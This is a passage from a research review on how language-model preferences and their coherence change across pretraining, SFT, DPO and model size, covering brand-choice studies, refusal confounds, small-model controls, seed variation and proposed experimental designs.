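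### Where brand recommendations change

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a similar change at DPO in a more ordinary preference, the choice of product brands. Language models tend to answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh put such questions to 102 models in 42 product categories. In 26 of the categories, the brand that models most often picked in a conversation about recommendations differed from the one they most often named.

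To find out when this happens, Parikh tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of training. Parikh gave every checkpoint a list of three brands (the one models usually name, the one they usually pick and a third option), followed by the question "Which one would you pick?". Parikh then started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand would come next. The prompt was plain text for the base models and in chat format for the later checkpoints.

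The table shows how often the model would choose the usual pick over the usual name, averaged over the 26 categories and both orders of the list.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Change at DPO | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

SFT changed the share by six points or less, and reinforcement learning after DPO changed it little. The comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is also the cleanest because both use the chat format, whereas the step from base model to SFT changes both the weights and the prompt.

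Position bias could still exaggerate the change at DPO. Parikh averages the probabilities from the two orders, so a strong position bias would hide part of a model's preference. If DPO reduced OLMo 3 7B's position bias, much of the model's 24-point rise could have occurred without any change in how it ranks the brands.

Parikh's questions without a list avoid this problem. They measure how much asking "Can you recommend" instead of "Name" raises the odds of the usual pick over the usual name. In Tulu 3 8B, the change in wording multiplies these odds by about 5.8 in the base model, 5.5 after SFT, 11.8 after DPO and 9.5 after reinforcement learning. Most of the effect, measured in log-odds, was therefore present before post-training, and DPO strengthened it. The odds also rise at DPO in the two OLMo models.

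The base models' completions also support this. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

DPO seems to do more than make answers firmer. If it only strengthened existing leanings, it should mostly raise the brands that were already most obvious in the base model. Parikh found weak correlations in the opposite direction in all three models (−0.14 to −0.23), so DPO tended to raise less obvious brands.

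### Exceptions and the role of the data

The timing of the change depends partly on the scoring method. In one test, Parikh gave the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B lists of brands that the SFT checkpoint had written. Measured by log-probabilities, the share of the usual pick rose from 37% after SFT to 51% after DPO. In sampled answers, most of the increase came one stage later, with the share rising from 34% to 36% after DPO and then to 42% after reinforcement learning.

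OLMo 3.1 32B is another exception. When it answered directly instead of choosing from a list, the shift towards recommended brands had already grown considerably at SFT, and DPO increased it further. The type of question can therefore also affect which stage seems responsible.

The preference data contain almost no examples that could teach these picks directly. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used in OLMo 3's DPO stage for recommendations in the 26 categories. The better answer named the usual pick first in three cases, and the worse answer did so in one. Preferences can also change on subjects unrelated to brands. Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

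Parikh suspects that the models pick up the preferences of the language models that judged the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, and DPO moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards GPT-4o's preferences (interval 2 to 14). A similar test on the two OLMo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the likely source, found no clear effect. Whatever the mechanism, researchers can't rule out DPO as a source of preferences just because the outcomes in question never appear in its data.

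These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which SFT changed models' political answers more readily than preference optimisation did. The training data probably explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues deliberately put opinions into the SFT examples, while the SFT data for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 contain few brand recommendations. A stage's influence on preferences depends on the content of its data as well as on the training method.

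### Refusals

A change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in its values. Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked OLMo 3 7B through post-training in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* and found that safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could largely predict the DPO changes from the preference data without training a model (rank correlation 0.74).

But most of the change at DPO came from the model refusing less often, according to MATS, which hosts a summary of the study. The researchers think their prediction method probably picked up this simpler tendency. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* shows the link in a plot of OLMo's training, where each value is coloured by how many of its examples are refusals.

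Refusals could distort a coherence score in a similar way. Suppose an SFT checkpoint often refuses to choose between outcomes that involve deaths, and the model refuses less often after DPO. The score could then rise because the model answers more often. Reporting the total probability of "A" and "B" at every checkpoint, separately for each type of outcome, would reveal this.

### Checkpoints within pretraining

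All three main studies above start with models that have finished pretraining, so they can show what post-training adds but not how a ranking forms during pretraining. To study that, researchers would have to fit utilities to a series of pretraining checkpoints such as Pythia's.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured when Pythia models came to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". The preference began to develop before the models had read 100 million tokens (about step 50) and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The models' internal representations of words began to approach their final form well after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion (about step 48,000). Most of Pythia's checkpoints before step 1,000 would therefore be useful mainly as near-random controls.

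Following instructions takes longer, and Pythia may never learn it well enough. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues note that early checkpoints can hardly follow prompts. They gave the models lists of ten words and asked them to pick three very different words from each list. Ten words make 120 possible sets of three, so a model that ignored the request would give the ten most varied sets about 8% of the total probability. Even the larger models gave those sets close to 8% at the start of training and again at the end.

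A lettered preference test on Pythia would thus probably produce cycle rates near 25% throughout, or a rise when the model began to connect letters with options. Sentence completions would work better, as would a stronger model such as OLMo 3. Either way, the researcher should repeat the city-population control at every checkpoint. If the factual ranking becomes consistent long before the preferences do, difficulty with the format can't explain the delay.

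Intermediate checkpoints also differ from finished models in their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it as pretraining proceeds. While it is high, the weights jump around a good solution instead of settling into it, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is typically worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Preferences might also vary more between checkpoints while the learning rate is high.

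Coherence could therefore rise near the end of pretraining because the learning rate fell. Developers often add instruction-like data in the same period, which makes the causes hard to separate. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, researchers can briefly continue training an intermediate checkpoint on the same kind of text while lowering the learning rate to zero. Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute and cancels some of the fluctuation between them. If either method greatly raises coherence, the score at the original checkpoint understated what the model had learned.

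Researchers should also correlate the utilities from each checkpoint with those of the final model. If the ranking at the end of pretraining already correlated at 0.9 with the final model's, and decisiveness rose mostly at DPO, then the ranking would come largely from pretraining text, and DPO would have made the model express it more firmly. A low correlation that jumped at DPO would suggest DPO had changed the ranking itself. Before drawing either conclusion, researchers would have to check how well repeated fits to the same checkpoint agree.

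### Rerunning a stage

Even a clean rise between two checkpoints shows only that something in the training stage between them caused it. Rerunning that stage with changes can identify the cause. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for a harmful behaviour that appears in OLMo 2 during DPO. The researchers ranked the preference pairs by their likely contribution to the behaviour. They then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped which answer in each counted as better, and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They also reran it with the original data for comparison.

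The same method would suit preference coherence. Researchers could rerun DPO on three versions of the data: the original, one without any pairs that involve moral or personal judgments, and one with only maths problems. Each run would start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same number of pairs. If coherence rose equally in all three, firmer answers or better format-following would be the likely cause. If it rose much more with the original data, even after the models were matched for decisiveness, the judgments in the data would explain at least part of the increase.

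## Small models and size series

Most families of language models include several small models, which take little compute to run. Researchers can use these as controls if they assume that a network with one or three billion parameters is too simple to have values of its own. If a small model's choices fit a single ranking as well as a large model's do, coherence can't be good evidence of values. Mazeika and colleagues found instead that coherence rises with capability, and concluded that values emerge as models grow.

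Both arguments work only if size changes a model's values and little else that affects the coherence score. But a larger model usually knows more about the outcomes, understands the sentences better, follows the question format more reliably and answers more firmly. Any of these differences could raise its score.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested separately what models know and how they use that knowledge to make comparisons. They asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters which of two rivers is longer, which of two cities has more people, and similar questions on eight other subjects. They also asked each model for the lengths and populations.

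Comparing the numbers a model gave for each item produced the right answer much more often than asking the model to compare the items directly. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they did worse at comparing.

Item order had the largest effect of any shortcut the researchers tested. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position it favoured. For the smallest models, three superficial cues (position, fame, and association with words such as "longest") predicted choices better than the models' own numerical estimates did. Asking the models to write out their reasoning narrowed the gap between model sizes.

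A small model could therefore have learned which outcomes people value and still choose between them mostly by position. Its low coherence score would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

A model with a low consistency score can also rank items fairly well. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They had the models rank 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand and 200 student essays by quality, and compared the rankings with human ratings. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as a tie. Nearly all the violations of transitivity involved ties. The model had no clear choice between A and B or between B and C, but clearly chose between A and C.

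On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its choice after a swap in only 22% of pairs, compared with 76% for the 12-billion-parameter version. It violated transitivity in 27% of triples, compared with 8% for the larger model. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the larger model. On the essays, Ministral-3-3B violated transitivity in 7.5% of triples, compared with 3.6% for the 14-billion-parameter version, but ranked the essays about as well.

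A model's consistency on the quarter of pairs that people had rated furthest apart was the best predictor of its ranking accuracy. Across 12 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.56 for consistency on all pairs. Comparisons across model sizes should therefore report consistency on clear-cut pairs separately, because a small model's inconsistency on close pairs can otherwise look like the absence of a ranking.

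### A better measure of capability

Using MMLU as the horizontal axis adds to the problem, because MMLU is also a multiple-choice test with lettered options. A model that picks letters without regard to the options will score about 25% on MMLU and have a cycle rate of about 25% on preferences. As a model gets better at following the format, both scores improve, even if its knowledge and preferences stay the same.

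The composite index that Wang and colleagues used has more room to distinguish the strongest models, but some of the trend may reflect the effect of reasoning on choices. The six models with the lowest scores all answered without reasoning first, while the six with the highest either always reasoned or could decide whether to.

Accuracy on factual pairs would be a more suitable axis. Researchers would proceed as follows:

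1. Each model compares items by a known quantity, such as population, with the same prompt format, option orders and scoring as in the preference test.
2. Each model also states the quantities directly, which measures its knowledge separately.
3. The researchers plot preference coherence against accuracy on the factual pairs, with one point per model.

If small and large models fall on the same curve when preference coherence is plotted against factual accuracy, better test-taking is enough to explain the size trend. If large models have more coherent preferences than small ones with the same factual accuracy, something else must also change with size, possibly the models' values or their knowledge of what people value.

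A regression can estimate how much of the trend remains:

coherence = a + b · (factual accuracy) + c · log(number of parameters)

The coefficient c is the effect of size among models with equal factual accuracy. It is hard to estimate if size and accuracy rise together. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of c is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, other things being equal. The sample should therefore include models whose factual accuracy is unusual for their size. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, for example, one ranking was enough to describe how Gemma 3 12B compared city populations, while about three were needed for two models with 14 billion parameters.

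A model can answer factual questions about cities consistently by ranking the cities by fame, so the less famous city should be the right answer in half the pairs. City names are easier to read than descriptions of world events. Putting each fact in a sentence about as long as the outcome descriptions would reduce this difference. The factual list also needs about the same share of close comparisons as the outcome list, since those produce most of the inconsistency.

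### Size and reasoning in the ladder study

More recent results don't show coherence simply rising with model size. *Incoherent Values?* tests whether improving an outcome ever makes a model choose it less often, and the middle-sized of the three GPT-5.4 models did best.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Direct comparisons, reasoning off | Direct comparisons, reasoning on |
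|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 90.8% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0% | – | 95.9% | – |

The last two columns show how often a model picked the intended better version when it compared two tiers of the same ladder.

On strict monotonicity, the two small open models match the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. The researchers conclude that coherence does not depend primarily on parameter count. But accuracy on the direct comparisons does rise with size, from Nano to Mini to standard, and the three-billion-parameter model has the lowest score. Some of that trend may reflect similarity to GPT-5.5, which checked the intended order of the tiers and may judge outcomes more like the standard GPT-5.4 than like Ministral.

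Strict monotonicity could also favour small models, because flat curves pass and a model that always picked the first option would produce only flat curves. Ministral 3B clearly does not always pick the first option, since 83.6% of its curves have a significant trend. However, a weaker position bias would still create ties, which make a curve less likely to fail. Ministral 3B's strict monotonicity score of 58.2% is therefore weak evidence that a small model is as coherent as a large one.

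Reasoning raised Nano's score by 33 percentage points, putting it above the standard model without reasoning. Part of this gain may come from flatter curves, since reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all three GPT-5.4 models (from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano). Outside this family, reasoning raised strict monotonicity by only 4 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 points in Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered it by 9 points in GLM-4.5.

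The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out an existing order rather than creating one, because it helped least on subjects where models were least coherent. With reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on human life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Religion is a poor test of this idea, though, because it has a single ladder with 30 curves, so the rise means only one more curve passed.

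### Held-out accuracy near its ceiling

Held-out accuracy now barely differs between small and large models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* measured it for seven post-trained models on four subjects.

| Model | Mean | Policies | Countries | Animals | Religions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.953 | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
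| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.917 | 0.987 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.891 | 0.959 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.936 | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.977 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.925 | 0.976 |

Qwen3.5-9B has a mean of 0.936, close to the overall mean of 0.944 and slightly above the mean for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model. The seven models' means fall within 2.2 percentage points of one another, while the subject means range more widely, from 0.921 for policies to 0.986 for religions.

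The choice of outcomes may make the test easier. For religions, animals and countries, the outcomes are numbers of lives saved in a given group. A model that picked the larger number would be easy to predict whenever the numbers differed. A model can't use this shortcut for policies, where Qwen3.5-9B ties for the lowest score. A size comparison would need more outcomes like the policies, or a measure that also scores how close the predicted probabilities are to the observed ones.

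These results are compatible with those of the ladder study because the ladder measure is stricter. Held-out accuracy counts each correctly predicted pair, while a ladder curve fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way. If the steps were independent, Ministral 3B's 58.2% would mean that about 91% of them went the right way. A model can therefore have high held-out accuracy and still fail on many curves.

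### Why a small model may not be free of values

Even clear evidence that small models are coherent would not show that coherence can exist without values, because a small instruct model goes through the same kind of post-training as a large one, often with similar examples and judgments about which answers are better. If post-training can instil values, it may do so in a model with three billion parameters as well as in one with 300 billion.

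Many small models are also trained by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model, the student, on the answers or probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Liu and colleagues showed that students with one to three billion parameters can pick up a teacher's political leanings even from its answers to maths problems. A distilled model's coherent preference ranking could likewise be copied from its teacher. Since some developers also use distillation during pretraining, even a small base model may not be independent of a larger assistant.

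*Incoherent Values?* suggests that distillation might make a student more coherent than its teacher, which could explain why GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard model. Distillation could do this by removing noise. Suppose a teacher picks a horse over a kayak 70% of the time. A student trained only on the teacher's most likely answers would see the horse chosen every time, and would learn to prefer it more consistently than the teacher does. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would instead learn to pick the horse 70% of the time.

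The study did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by training some copies of a small base model on a large assistant's answers and other copies on human answers to the same questions. If the first group's utilities correlated much more strongly with the assistant's, the small models would have inherited at least part of their ranking from it.

### Differences between training runs

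A single small model may also perform unusually well or badly by chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. The runs at each size used the same training text and settings but different random seeds.

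One task was to continue a repeated sequence by giving 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned the task at very different times, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

The probability of the right answer rose abruptly when certain attention heads began attending to the relevant earlier numbers. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the rise, which recovered most of the new ability. To connect the letter "A" with the text after "Option A", a model must also find the right earlier tokens, so format-following might appear just as unpredictably.

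Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such a split on MMLU. They gave the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups. One scored close to 0% because it failed to produce answers in the right format. The other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing.

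All 80 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around 25% or higher with the same mixture. Size may not be the only reason for the difference between the two models, since the larger one was trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two. A researcher who used only one copy of the smaller model could have concluded that models of this size can follow the format or that they can't, depending on the seed.

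Variation between seeds also affects trends across model sizes. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that performance rose suddenly with size for some seeds and almost steadily for others. A sudden rise in preference coherence from one model to a larger one might likewise mean only that one run had learned the format and the other hadn't.

Averaging the runs isn't enough to solve this. If four out of ten runs have a cycle rate of 25% and the other six have a rate of 5%, the average is 13%, which is not the rate of any run. A study should show each run separately and include enough runs to make failures likely to appear. If 30% of runs fail at a given size, there is a 17% chance that five runs will all succeed, and a 3% chance that ten will.

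Runs with similar scores can still give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released most of the training runs that Baherwani and colleagues used. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was stable across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose training error had suddenly jumped. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two runs had the same kappa on preference questions with two options, each chosen half the time, they would disagree on a quarter of the questions.

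Two small models could therefore have the same cycle rate but different rankings. Correlating their utilities would show how much of the ranking comes from the shared text and training method and how much from chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when accuracy was only beginning to improve, and other research suggests that models at this stage rely heavily on word frequency. Very small models might agree on a preference ranking for a similarly superficial reason, so high agreement would be ambiguous.

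These experiments involve small models and simple abilities. Nobody appears to have shown that preference coherence varies as much between runs of models with billions of parameters.

### Requirements for a size series

A series that could isolate the effect of size on preference coherence would need all of the following:

- **One data set.** Every model should learn from the same text, because different text can teach different rankings.
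- **One recipe.** The training stages and post-training examples should also be the same. No model should learn from a larger member of the series.
- **Several seeds.** Each size needs enough complete runs to reveal whether results fall into separate groups.
- **Base and instruct versions at every size.** These show whether the effect of post-training itself changes with size.

Researchers can compare how coherence changes with size in base and instruct versions of the same models. If it rises by the same amount in both, the likely cause is pretraining or better test-taking. If it rises only in the instruct versions, post-training must have a larger effect on bigger models. Researchers would still need to match the models for decisiveness and check their factual rankings before attributing that effect to values.

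No public series appears to meet all four requirements as of December 2026. The PolyPythias runs have one data set, one recipe and ten seeds per size, but they stop at 410 million parameters and include only base models. Even the largest perform at chance on several multiple-choice tests. The original Pythia series extends to 12 billion parameters but has only one run at each size. van der Wal and colleagues describe another group's ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, whose checkpoints were not public. OLMo has base and instruct versions at several sizes, but not repeated pretraining runs at each size.

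A design that needs less compute would start from existing base models of several sizes and repeat only the post-training, using the same examples and about ten seeds for each model. It would miss differences that arise in pretraining, but it would show whether one instruct model is typical of its size. The smallest models in the series should be large enough that most runs pass the format checks. Below that size, a rise in coherence would mainly show that models were learning to answer the question.
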